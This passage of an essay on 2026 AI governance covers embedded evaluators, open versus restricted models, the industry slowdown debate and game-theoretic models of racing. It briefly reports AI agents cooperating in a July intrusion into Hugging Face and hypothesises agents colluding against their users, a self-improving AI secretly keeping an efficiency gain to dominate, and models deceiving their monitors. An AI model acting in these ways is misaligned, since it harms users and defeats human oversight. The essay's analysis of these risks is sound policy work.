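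Under an unusual restriction, Apollo Research can't publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The restriction limits what readers will learn from staff who know about a problem that left no written record.

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but concludes that they have less access than Altman promised. His case is strong, because OpenAI gives each team only the access its assessment needs, whereas an evaluator with employee-like access could also investigate unexpected evidence. He also notes that OpenAI mentioned the White House accord in its announcement but not Altman's stronger pledge. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it could widen access later.

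Other critics doubt that METR is independent enough for the job. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. He argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors, that it has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time.

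METR has published criticisms of Anthropic that a captured evaluator would be unlikely to write. It said the company had plausibly crossed a warning threshold, and it called the company's case against misalignment inadequate. But nobody can see which criticisms a friendly evaluator might have softened or left out, and Anthropic can still end the arrangement. Bank supervisors answer to a government, and a bank that dislikes their findings can't send them away. Amodei's comparison to bank supervisors would fit better if governments required embedded evaluators, as he has asked them to, and also didn't let companies choose them.

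For now, each company chooses its own evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. It is less clear who pays them. METR is a nonprofit, but Accenture and Goodfire are businesses and may hope to win more contracts from the companies they assess. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI, although he cites a report that Goodfire turned down a possible purchase by OpenAI worth more than $5 billion.

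Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators with a developer may achieve little if the evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on development decisions. Apollo proposes that a developer state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove each one. Rivals would then know exactly what a favourable report had established. They would learn more if the developer also said beforehand how it would respond to a failed claim.

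An evaluator that Anthropic and Meta chose together would probably persuade more people than one that either chose alone. METR is the closest example. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its pilot assessment of misalignment risks from agents that developers use internally, published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But xAI and the Chinese developers did not take part.

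## Whether advanced AI should be spread widely or held by a few

Even if all developers trusted the same outside evaluators, they would still have to decide who should be able to use the most capable models. Mark Zuckerberg favours giving nearly everyone access and thinks this would make the world safer. Anthropic and OpenAI also favour wide access to most AI, but want to hold back models that could do great harm until safeguards are ready. The two sides disagree about facts, such as whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new model, and about how much liberty people should give up for safety.

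### Zuckerberg's argument for wide distribution

In Meta's essay of 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg argues that no single superintelligence could be good to everyone, because people want different things and any one system would have to put some people's values ahead of others'. He thinks most developers hope to perfect a single system that is good for humanity. In his view, more safety research would not help, because the conflict is between people.

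Zuckerberg next argues that people with competing interests restrain one another, as the branches of a democratic government do. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, one person with superhuman hacking ability could break into almost anything, but if everyone had it, people would use it to repair every system. He concludes that safety comes from spreading superintelligence so widely that no person, company, government or AI has far more of it than everyone else.

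Meta plans to spread advanced AI widely by offering billions of people a free or cheap personal agent and by releasing open-weight models. It has released one, Muse Glimmer, and promised to release a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg*. In an interview for that article, Zuckerberg said he was "more worried about centralization than I am about any of the specific risks" that others raise. He thinks the most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

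The first step of Zuckerberg's argument is too weak to support his conclusion. No AI could satisfy everyone, but one could still avoid outcomes that nearly everyone opposes, such as human extinction. His examples also compare one person having superintelligence with everyone having it equally. PPC Land points out that he does not discuss access that is broad but unequal. Under Meta's plan, paying users would bid for computing power in an auction, so some people could get much more out of the same model than others. Zuckerberg relies on such inequality himself when he says that police and armed forces will stay ahead of criminals because they will have more computing power. A large company could use the same advantage against its customers.

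### The argument for holding some models back

In July 2026, 77 organisations signed a letter defending open-weight models, as PPC Land reported. Amodei replied in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July. He agreed that open models widen access, increase competition and give customers more control. He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good and said his company had never asked for a ban. But he rejected the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more.

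Part of his concern is that developers can never withdraw an open-weight model after releasing it. If researchers find a dangerous ability a month later, copies will already be on machines the developer cannot reach. Developers also find it very hard to put safeguards on these models or monitor how people use them. Meta's planned private mode, in which the company could not see what a user asks, might cause a similar problem for hosted models unless filters can work without revealing the conversation.

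Some harms also need only one malicious or reckless user. If each of *n* users independently has a probability *q* of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

Suppose *q*, the chance that any one user causes a catastrophe, is one in a billion. With 1,000 users, the chance of a catastrophe is one in a million, but with a billion users it is 63%. Zuckerberg could answer that wide access would also strengthen society's defences. If better defences cut *q* a hundredfold, the chance with a billion users would fall to 1%, still about 10,000 times the one-in-a-million chance with 1,000 users. These figures are invented, and they leave out the danger that worries Zuckerberg most, which is what the 1,000 users might do to everyone else.

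OpenAI shares more of Zuckerberg's aims. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that ordinary people, rather than a small handful of companies, should hold power over AI. But he also warned that very capable models might make it easier to create a new pathogen. He wants OpenAI to err on the side of caution and relax its limits as evidence accumulates, and he can imagine periods when it would give people less freedom to use AI in exchange for more resilience. Zuckerberg would wait for harmful examples before changing course on biological weapons, which puts the burden of proof on those who want limits.

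A balance of power between people would not by itself give them control over their AI systems. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* criticises Zuckerberg for treating safety as a question of who has AI when developers still struggle to control it. If all personal agents had the same hidden fault, distributing them widely would spread the fault. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, accept that competition helps prevent concentrated power. But they warn that humans may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it is vastly beyond their understanding. Faisal (2026) quotes this warning in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

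Zuckerberg argues that billions of people will not adopt agents they distrust, so mass adoption would mean developers had solved alignment with individuals' interests. Billions of users would quickly expose common faults, but they could easily come to trust an agent whose faults appear only rarely, or only once it becomes more capable.

### Who would hold the power

The companies that want to restrict the most capable models would also control them. Critics accused Anthropic of using safety to shield its closed models from competition, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei himself named AI companies as a serious risk in a January essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), because they control large data centres and could use their products to brainwash huge numbers of people. He has also said he is "at least somewhat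 uncomfortable" with how much power is concentrating in the industry, as Fortune (2026) reported.

Amodei admits the danger and wants government rules and outside evaluators to restrain the companies, but this may only partly reassure someone who fears governments as much as companies.

Meta's plan leaves a good deal of power with Meta. A company that hosts billions of personal agents can change them or cut people off, and only releasing a model's weights openly puts that model outside the company's control. Zuckerberg says he should not be the sole decision-maker, and Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve its safety criteria and check each release against them. But he also notes that Meta is founder-controlled, which makes it less certain that the directors could resist him. Platformer adds that many of his proposals, such as faster approval for data centres, would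 help Meta's business.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

In software, whether advanced AI should be spread widely depends partly on how quickly people install fixes. Suppose attackers need 60 days to find and exploit a flaw. Defenders need 50 days to find it and another 40 to get everyone to install the fix, so users are exposed for 30 days. If a widely available new model lets both sides find the flaw in 5 days but installation still takes 40, users are exposed for 40 days, and wide access has made them less safe. If AI also cuts installation to 10 days, the exposure falls to 10 days.

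The evidence from 2026 shows that defenders benefit from capable models, but it doesn't show that they benefit more than attackers do. Hugging Face, for example, relied on an open-weight model to analyse the July break-in. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) reports that in October, AI systems found critical flaws in the internet's core infrastructure, which led to an urgent effort to secure software worldwide. Dean Ball, who is OpenAI's head of strategic futures but was giving his own views, describes a race to use this ability for good before malicious actors use it for harm.

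Restrictions can also hurt defenders. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic models, the first such controls on specific AI models. The Next Web reported that within days about 100 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter asking for a reversal. Anthropic argued that the abilities in question were already widely available from other models, which The Next Web noted resembles the case for open weights. The letter is good evidence of what experienced defenders want, but they see their own losses from a restriction more easily than the attacks it prevents.

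Amodei says rigorous testing before release should settle such questions. Testing can measure what a model can do, but not how quickly hospitals and small businesses will install fixes. A better study would record when attackers first exploited each flaw and when most users had fixed it, then compare the results from before and after the release of a capable open-weight model.

Biology may favour attackers more. Amodei worries that a model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. Zuckerberg hopes that faster drug discovery and approval would shorten that time. Uplift trials measure only how much AI helps attackers. Timed exercises in which laboratories develop a countermeasure to a harmless stand-in for a new virus would help show how quickly defenders could respond,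 especially if they included manufacturing and distribution.

### Whether rival AIs restrain one another

Hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated in the July intrusion, which is evidence against assuming that agents will police one another. But those agents came from one developer and had similar tasks, whereas Zuckerberg wants agents that serve different people and come from companies with different values. The model that helped Hugging Face investigate is a small example of what he wants, since it came from another developer, Z.ai, though people were directing it and it helped only after the break-in.

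Researchers could test the idea more directly by putting agents from several developers in one simulated economy and giving them opportunities to collude against their users. The results would support Zuckerberg's view if agents usually reported one another, and would support it more strongly if they still did so when collusion was very profitable. If agents from different developers colluded as readily as copies of a single agent, adding developers would offer little protection.

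Zuckerberg says the balance could also fail if a self-improving AI learned to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity and kept that discovery to itself. It would then need only about 1% of the world's computing power to match everyone else combined, because 1 × 100 is roughly equal to the other 99. He therefore wants companies to devote a large majority of their computing power to people's own goals. But a majority would not be enough unless people's agents received the same improvement, so the balance depends on how quickly such discoveries spread. Zuckerberg says rivals copy innovations within months, which may be too slow if a system can improve itself greatly in weeks.

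### What a month's lead over China is worth

Zuckerberg argues that delaying American releases "even by a month" could endanger the country's lead over foreign rivals. The effect of a one-month delay depends first on the size of the lead, since it would use up half of a two-month lead but only a twelfth of a one-year lead.

Amodei says distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs, can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. When Kimi K3 appeared in July, Axios described it as approaching American frontier performance, but the British and American institutes found it significantly weaker at hacking. A country can therefore be further behind on some skills than on others. Regularly testing both countries' best models on unpublished tasks would show whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

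Delaying a release is also different from delaying development. A company that holds back a finished model for a month can keep training the next one, and its government can use the finished model in the meantime. The delay might slow rivals that rely on distillation, since they would have to wait for access. Zuckerberg wants the law to protect distillation because he thinks open models depend on it, although distillation may also help China catch up.

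His essay includes exceptions. He says that if American developers extend their lead by more than a few months, taking more time over new risks may lead to safer solutions. Better estimates of the lead could therefore change his view of a particular delay. But they would not show how much military or economic advantage each month of lead gives, which is harder to measure and may depend on what the newest models can do.

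### Weighing concentrated power against misuse

Suppose both sides accepted the same answers to all these questions. The invented figures below give the chance of each disaster under two policies.

| Policy | Catastrophic misuse | Lasting concentration of power |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the most capable models | 1% | 5% |
| Release them widely | 4% | 1% |

Someone who thinks the two disasters are equally bad should prefer wide release, because the total risk is 5% under wide release and 6% under restriction. Someone who thinks misuse is twice as bad should count it double, which gives 9 for wide release and 7 for restriction. These two people agree on every probability but choose opposite policies. A person who values liberty for its own sake would count a further loss under restriction, since it limits everyone's choices, including those of the great majority who would never harm anyone.

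Evidence can still help here. If a study showed that good defences would cut the chance of misuse under wide release from 4% to 1.5%, both people would favour wide release. If it showed instead that unequal computing power would leave a 4.5% chance of concentrated power even under wide release, both would favour restriction. In either case, they would keep their values but learn that one policy served those values badly. Only someone who thought misuse at least eight times as bad as concentrated power would still favour restriction after the first finding.

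Evidence that one self-improving system could end up dominating everyone would give a person who cares most about liberty reason to reconsider open release. Someone who cares most about safety has reason to reconsider restrictions if they turn out mainly to keep useful tools from defenders. Altman now calls OpenAI's early nervousness about releasing the weights of GPT-2, a much weaker model than today's, "a misplaced worry". That experience shows that caution can be excessive, but it is little evidence about the risks of models that might help someone make a virus.

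Evidence can also reveal policies that people with different values accept. Zuckerberg proposes that developers share unfinished versions of new models with the government, so that the government can fix weaknesses in important systems without delaying the public release. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Testing the unfinished versions might satisfy much of both demands. The final version would need testing too, because a model can gain abilities late in training. Zuckerberg and Amodei would also still disagree about what to do if a model failed just before its release date.

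Technical research might narrow the disagreement further. Amodei cites work by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. If such methods let a developer release a model's useful abilities without its dangerous ones, people could have broad access with less risk of misuse. Before anyone relied on these methods, outside teams would need to test them by trying hard to restore the dangerous abilities.

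### Whether people should ever hand decisions to AI

In November 2026 a related argument broke out over how much people should let AI decide. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once this is safe. It also cited Amodei's February remark that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

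Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that drives a car or designs a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

Part of this dispute is about what Amodei had said, which anyone can check. The article's headline referred to surrendering free will, but its text described handing over some decisions, a much weaker claim. It also reported his view that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they decide worse than AI would. However, The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his previous remarks. Castro reports that he did cite earlier essays and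 interviews in support of democratic oversight, so he apparently left out the remarks that Axios had found most troubling. One of those, from a 2024 essay, described an economy in which AI systems distribute resources. That sounds closer to governing than to driving a car, although he presented it only as a possibility.

Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). Castro, too, suggests that the leaders may be closer in practice than they sound, since Altman and Amodei both say people must stay in control and both sell systems that do more and more work on their own.

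The remaining question is mostly about who should decide. If AI drove more safely than people, that would be a strong reason to let it drive. But if it wrote better budgets than elected governments, many people would still want to elect the government, because they value choosing for themselves. Amodei says society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security, and evidence that AI performed better would not refute that view.

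But his distinction between tasks and government may be hard to maintain. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that people will stop understanding finance, politics and science even if no machine formally takes power. Thousands of individually sensible decisions to automate tasks could together leave voters unable to judge what their government is doing. Researchers could look for early signs of this by testing, for example, whether officials can explain and overturn the automated decisions they are responsible for.

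People also disagree about whether a handover to AI is avoidable, which is a factual question. Ball says many in the industry think AI will inevitably take over from humans as the driving force in society, without agreeing that this is good (The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026)). Someone who accepts a handover only because it seems inevitable might change their mind if institutions showed that they could use very capable AI and still overrule it.

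OpenAI's November proposal would limit how far superintelligence may exceed people, and would require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before each increase. The company suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and basing the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the proposal does not specify where that limit should be or who would enforce it. Experiments could show when people stop noticing a model's mistakes or deceptions. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. Someone who cared more about curing diseases might accept the same experimental results and still want to go further.

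## The 2026 dispute over slowing down AI development

OpenAI's November proposal followed months of argument about whether AI companies should slow down. Several of their leaders agreed that the danger was serious, but none was willing to stop alone. Shared evidence can help when commercial interests distort what executives believe and tell the public, but it helps much less when executives already understand the danger and have commercial reasons not to slow down.

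### From Anthropic's June post to Amodei's plan

In a June post, Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let governments and leading developers slow or temporarily pause frontier development together. Co-founder Jack Clark wrote the post with Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm. Quartz reported that Clark told CNN he had a gas pedal but no brake pedal.

Clark and Favaro argued against Anthropic pausing alone, saying this would change which company led the field without giving society the wider deliberation it needed. A joint pause would require each company to verify that the others had stopped, which Clark and Favaro expected to be harder than checking a nuclear treaty. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and the equipment has many ordinary uses. A developer that secretly continued might take the lead. Anthropic had already weakened its earlier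 pledge to halt, citing a political climate that put national competitiveness ahead of precaution.

Amodei also wanted the government to be able to stop dangerous models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on 10 June.

The staff petition, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. It did not ask any company to slow down yet. A policy specialist who had talked to many of the signatories said that they did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The petition is therefore good evidence that people at rival companies want a way to slow development, but it doesn't show when they would use it.

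Amodei's plan of 12 September went further. It has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer takes in embedded evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance without checks.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. Training would continue. The first step matters for the second because evaluators inside a company could tell its rivals whether it was keeping to an agreed limit. Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination between companies were legally difficult and would need government support.

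Murphy (2026) reports in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that Altman and Musk backed the call the same day. OpenAI had published its own position days earlier, calling for federal rules on testing and incident reporting, shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement, and international methods for deciding when development should slow or stop. ABC News reported that OpenAI was also prepared to work with other frontier developers without government support.

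### The regulator that disappeared and the accord that replaced it

The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* described a draft Trump administration order, circulated over the summer, that would have created a self-regulatory organisation for frontier AI developers. By 4 September, officials were weighing two versions of the organisation, both to be run by industry, and Zuckerberg had reportedly telephoned Trump about the idea (Constantin, 2026, *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*).

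OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were meanwhile discussing a standards body of their own, modelled on the organisation that oversees American brokers and investment firms (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against this too (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026).

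Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang then made separate calls to the White House in the second week of September, and the proposed federal body disappeared. *Gang of 3* (Duprey, 2026) presents the calls as opposition to regulation. The calls may have ended the proposal, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation because the draft order had already stalled. They also make Musk's brief endorsement of Amodei harder to interpret, although someone can want slower progress without wanting a federal regulator.

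Trump publicly sided with the less worried executives. He called Huang from the stage of a conference in Los Angeles and said that robots would not take over the world, according to The News International's *Why Trump trusts Jensen Huang over AI safety warnings* (2026).

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company. They alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, but Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

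The subscribers may struggle to win. American courts normally require evidence that companies made an agreement, and executives who say similar things in public may have reached their views separately. But the suit could discourage cooperation. A joint slowdown needs companies to promise to slow down if their rivals do the same, and a plaintiff could use such a promise as evidence of a conspiracy.

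Trump invited the leading AI executives to lunch at the White House on 29 September and said they "have to self-police" (Kinnard, 2026, *'We can't stifle it': Trump says AI leaders 'have to self-police'*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The two most prominent opponents of a slowdown did much to shape the document, which supporters of a slowdown also signed. Zuckerberg drafted it and Huang helped win support for it, according to *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026).

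The accord asks companies to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, and to stop models from breaking into other systems. Outside auditors will check these controls, and an independent committee of each company's board will oversee the work. The accord does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* noted that the accord has no enforcement mechanism. Zuckerberg told reporters that it was only a start, and Amodei said how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

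Much of the accord repeats existing practice. Five of the six signatories had made similar promises after a summit in Seoul in 2024, according to Wallstreetcn's *特朗普的“AI自我监管”意味着什么？* (2026). Nvidia had not, so the accord may require the most from a company whose chief executive promoted it. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the accord lets chief executives mark their own homework. Londono was more favourable in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute. He called the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation that left other questions unanswered.

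The accord might still have some legal effect. The conservative lawyer Joel Thayer argued that a company that breaks a public promise is deceiving consumers, which the Federal Trade Commission can punish. The commission widened an inquiry into AI companies the next day. But it could enforce only the promises the companies had made, which did not include slowing down.

### How money can affect what companies believe and disclose

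Each side says the other's view of AI risk serves its business. According to Stan's *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (2026), Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of alarmism ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* argued that his fears conveniently crush his competition. Experts quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought both companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

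The opposite accusation is that Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang play down the danger because they have too much invested. Duprey notes that the three had already committed hundreds of billions of dollars to AI infrastructure. Huang pressed Amodei at the White House about why he gave such alarming public warnings, and Amodei replied that it was important to be honest.

Medical researchers have measured how much a sponsor's interests can affect findings. Lundh and colleagues' Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) pooled comparisons of company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. The company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Some of this difference could arise without bias, since companies may choose to test products that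 already look promising. But standard checks of study quality did not explain it. A sponsor can run a careful trial and still skew the result by comparing its product with a weak treatment or leaving out unwelcome findings.

Selective publication can have a larger effect. Turner and colleagues obtained the US drug regulator's records of 74 trials for *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008). The regulator had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published in journals. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive. Someone who read only the journals would have thought 94% of the trials succeeded, while the regulator had judged 51% positive.

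For example, suppose a safe AI model passes a certain kind of test 90% of the time and a dangerous model passes 30% of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of safety. Now suppose a company runs three independent tests of this kind and publishes one pass without mentioning the other two tests. A safe model would produce at least one pass 99.9% of the time and a dangerous one 66%, so the published pass has a ratio of only 1.5. If the company had published all three tests and the model had passed each, the ratio would have been 27.

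Disclosure rules seem to help. In a 2022 follow-up on newer antidepressants, Turner and colleagues found that journals had reported about half of the unfavourable trials as unfavourable, compared with about a tenth for the older drugs. Journals also exaggerated how well the newer drugs worked by roughly half as much. US law had begun to require companies to register more trials and report the results, but the comparison cannot prove that the law caused the improvement.

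AI companies could likewise announce their safety tests in advance and publish every result or explain why they withheld it. An outside party would also need a complete list of the tests. Turner and colleagues could find the missing trials only because the regulator had records of them, and no regulator has such records for AI. Embedded evaluators might compile the list if companies let them see abandoned tests as well as finished reports.

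Correcting for bias is harder with AI than with drugs. A drug company nearly always gains when its product looks effective and safe, so readers know which way its claims are likely to be biased. An AI company might gain by seeming safe, but also by announcing that its model is dangerously capable, because customers and investors want capable models. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion when it raised money in May, and it filed confidentially for its share sale soon afterwards. Its warnings could have frightened investors or impressed them, and readers can't tell from the warnings alone which Amodei expected.

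Formal disclosures to investors do not solve this problem. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that mistakes, misalignment and security flaws in autonomous systems could cause real harm, Duball reports. Companies can face lawsuits for misleading investors, which is a reason to take the warning seriously, but the same threat encourages them to list every conceivable risk. Actions that require a company to give something up, such as delaying its own training, are more informative.

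Incentives can also affect which safety measures a company supports. The day before the White House lunch, Nvidia and more than 100 partners launched a platform for monitoring AI agents that runs partly on separate chips. An analyst quoted by Wallstreetcn expects testing and auditing to increase demand for computing. Nvidia can therefore sincerely favour monitoring and profit from it while opposing rules that would reduce its chip sales. Monitoring may still work, but Nvidia's support is weak evidence that monitoring is enough.

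### Why companies that agree about the danger may still race

Better disclosure would give companies a more accurate picture of the danger, but it might not change what they do. A model from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows why.

Suppose two developers each decide whether to race or slow down. They agree that the chance of catastrophe is 5% if both race, 3% if only one does and 1% if neither does. A developer that races alone gains 10 and the other gains nothing. If both make the same choice, each gains 5. Both lose 100 if a catastrophe happens.

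If both slow down, each expects 5 − 1% × 100, or 4. If both race, each expects 5 − 5% × 100, or 0. If only one races, it expects 10 − 3, or 7, and the other expects 0 − 3, or −3.

Each developer therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. If its rival slows down, racing yields 7 and slowing yields 4. If its rival races, racing yields 0 and slowing yields −3. So both race and get 0, although each would get 4 if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The developers agree on all the facts, and neither is mistaken about the danger.

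The table shows what happens if new evidence persuades both developers that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought.

| Loss from a catastrophe | Both slow | Both race | If the rival slows: race / slow | If the rival races: race / slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0 | 7 / 4 | 0 / −3 |
| 200 | 3 | −5 | 4 / 3 | −5 / −6 |
| 300 | 2 | −10 | 1 / 2 | −10 / −9 |

If evidence raises the agreed loss from 100 to 200, both developers still race, even though each now expects to lose 5. If it raises the loss to 300, both slow down, even without an agreement.

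A developer does better by racing only when the loss from a catastrophe, *L*, is below 250. Whatever its rival does, racing gains the developer an extra 5 and adds 2 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, so the gain outweighs the added risk only when 5 is greater than 0.02 × *L*. This is the *c*/*H* rule again, where slowing down means giving up 5 to reduce the risk by 2 points. When both developers slow down, the risk falls by 4 points, and in this example neither gives up anything, because each still gains 5.

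Evidence about probabilities can matter in the same way. If research showed that one developer's slowdown would cut the risk by 6 points instead of 2, slowing down alone would be worthwhile even at a loss of 100. But a finding that raised the estimated risks of racing and slowing down by the same amount would alarm everyone without changing the choice. With more rivals, one developer's slowdown would probably cut the risk by less.

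The model fits the argument in Anthropic's June post but fits some other facts less well. Anthropic and OpenAI did delay some training on their own, perhaps because short delays do them little harm or because customers and staff reward caution. In the model, both developers would welcome a binding agreement, but Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown.

Meta's opposition therefore needs another explanation. Zuckerberg may think the danger is smaller, or that delay would harm the public or help China. He may also expect an agreement to favour his rivals. Nvidia's position is different because it sells chips to the competing companies and can profit whichever of them wins.

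### What verification and law could change

A penalty can end the race even if evidence does not. With a loss of 100, racing is always worth 3 more than slowing down, so a penalty above 3 would make slowing down the better choice. If inspectors caught only half of violations, the penalty would have to exceed 6. Evidence that the loss is 200 would still help, because the advantage of racing would fall to 1 and a penalty above 1 would be enough. A scientific assessment that could not stop the race by itself might therefore make it easier for a government to stop it.

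Verification can help even without a government, because faster detection makes an agreement easier to keep. Suppose the developers make the same choice every few months, and each slows down only while the other does. A developer that cheats gets 7 once, then 0 in every later round because its rival starts racing too. One that keeps the agreement gets 4 every round. If a developer values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, keeping the agreement is worth 4/(1 − *d*) in total, which exceeds the 7 from cheating when *d* is above about 43%. If cheating goes unnoticed for one extra round, the cheat gets 7 twice, and *d* must be above about 65%.

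But the calculation assumes that an honest developer can catch up once it discovers the cheating. If recursive self-improvement gave the cheater a permanent lead, punishment would come too late. Inspectors would then need to detect a forbidden training run while it was under way, perhaps by monitoring the use of large numbers of chips.

Antitrust relief would let companies make an agreement without fear of lawsuits like the one in September, but it would not make them keep it. The relief Amodei wants could be limited to talks about safety, with officials present and no discussion of prices or customers. A law that imposed the same waiting period on every frontier developer would avoid much of the difficulty, since companies would not need an agreement with one another. Such a law looks difficult to pass, because Trump opposes federal legislation and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that agreement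 in Congress had proved elusive.

Legal liability is another way to make companies bear the cost of racing. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that developers' decisions are unsafe partly because the American people bear the costs. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face intrusion. Lawsuits over smaller incidents could work like the penalty in the model, but they would work less well for a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth. No court could make a company worth 100 lose the 250 at which it would choose to slow down.

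All of these measures are hardest to apply across borders. An American law would not bind Chinese developers, so American companies could face as a group the same dilemma that each faces alone. That is why Amodei's plan includes a third step, and why the petition asked for tools that several countries could use. Verification abroad would probably have to come before most of the slowdown, because the American and Chinese governments have little reason to trust each other's promises.

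### Whether coordination would entrench the leaders

Critics reply that a coordinated slowdown would protect the companies already ahead. Suppose slowing down freezes the market, so the leader gains 9.5 and the follower only 0.5, instead of 5 each. With a loss of 100, the expected payoff from a joint slowdown is 8.5 for the leader and −0.5 for the follower. The follower would get 0 if both raced, so it would reject the agreement even if it accepted every estimate of the danger. The leader would gain enough to compensate it, for example by sharing technology, but antitrust authorities look for payments between competitors to restrain development.

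Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve themselves. He argues that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Supporters can read this as a promise that no developer will suffer for cooperating, but critics can take it to mean that the leading companies will stay ahead.

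The rules of a slowdown would determine how much it entrenches the leaders. A limit on the most capable models would constrain the leaders first and let other companies catch up until they reached the same limit. Expensive tests and audits for every developer would burden small companies most, because they have less revenue to pay for them. Regulators could exempt models well behind the frontier, as Altman wants to do for licences. That exemption would not address the concerns of a company such as Meta, which has the money to comply but may want to overtake the leaders.

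It also matters who writes and enforces the rules. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would have reason to design a standards body around their own methods, and Meta and Nvidia had the same opportunity with the White House accord. A body with independent members, seats for smaller developers and no veto for the largest would be harder to capture. Observers could then check whether prices rose, new companies still reached the frontier and the leaders' market shares became unusually stable. Such evidence might show Zuckerberg that a slowdown had not protected his rivals. He might still oppose a slowdown because he also thinks people lose out when useful AI reaches them later.

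## The International AI Safety Report as a shared assessment

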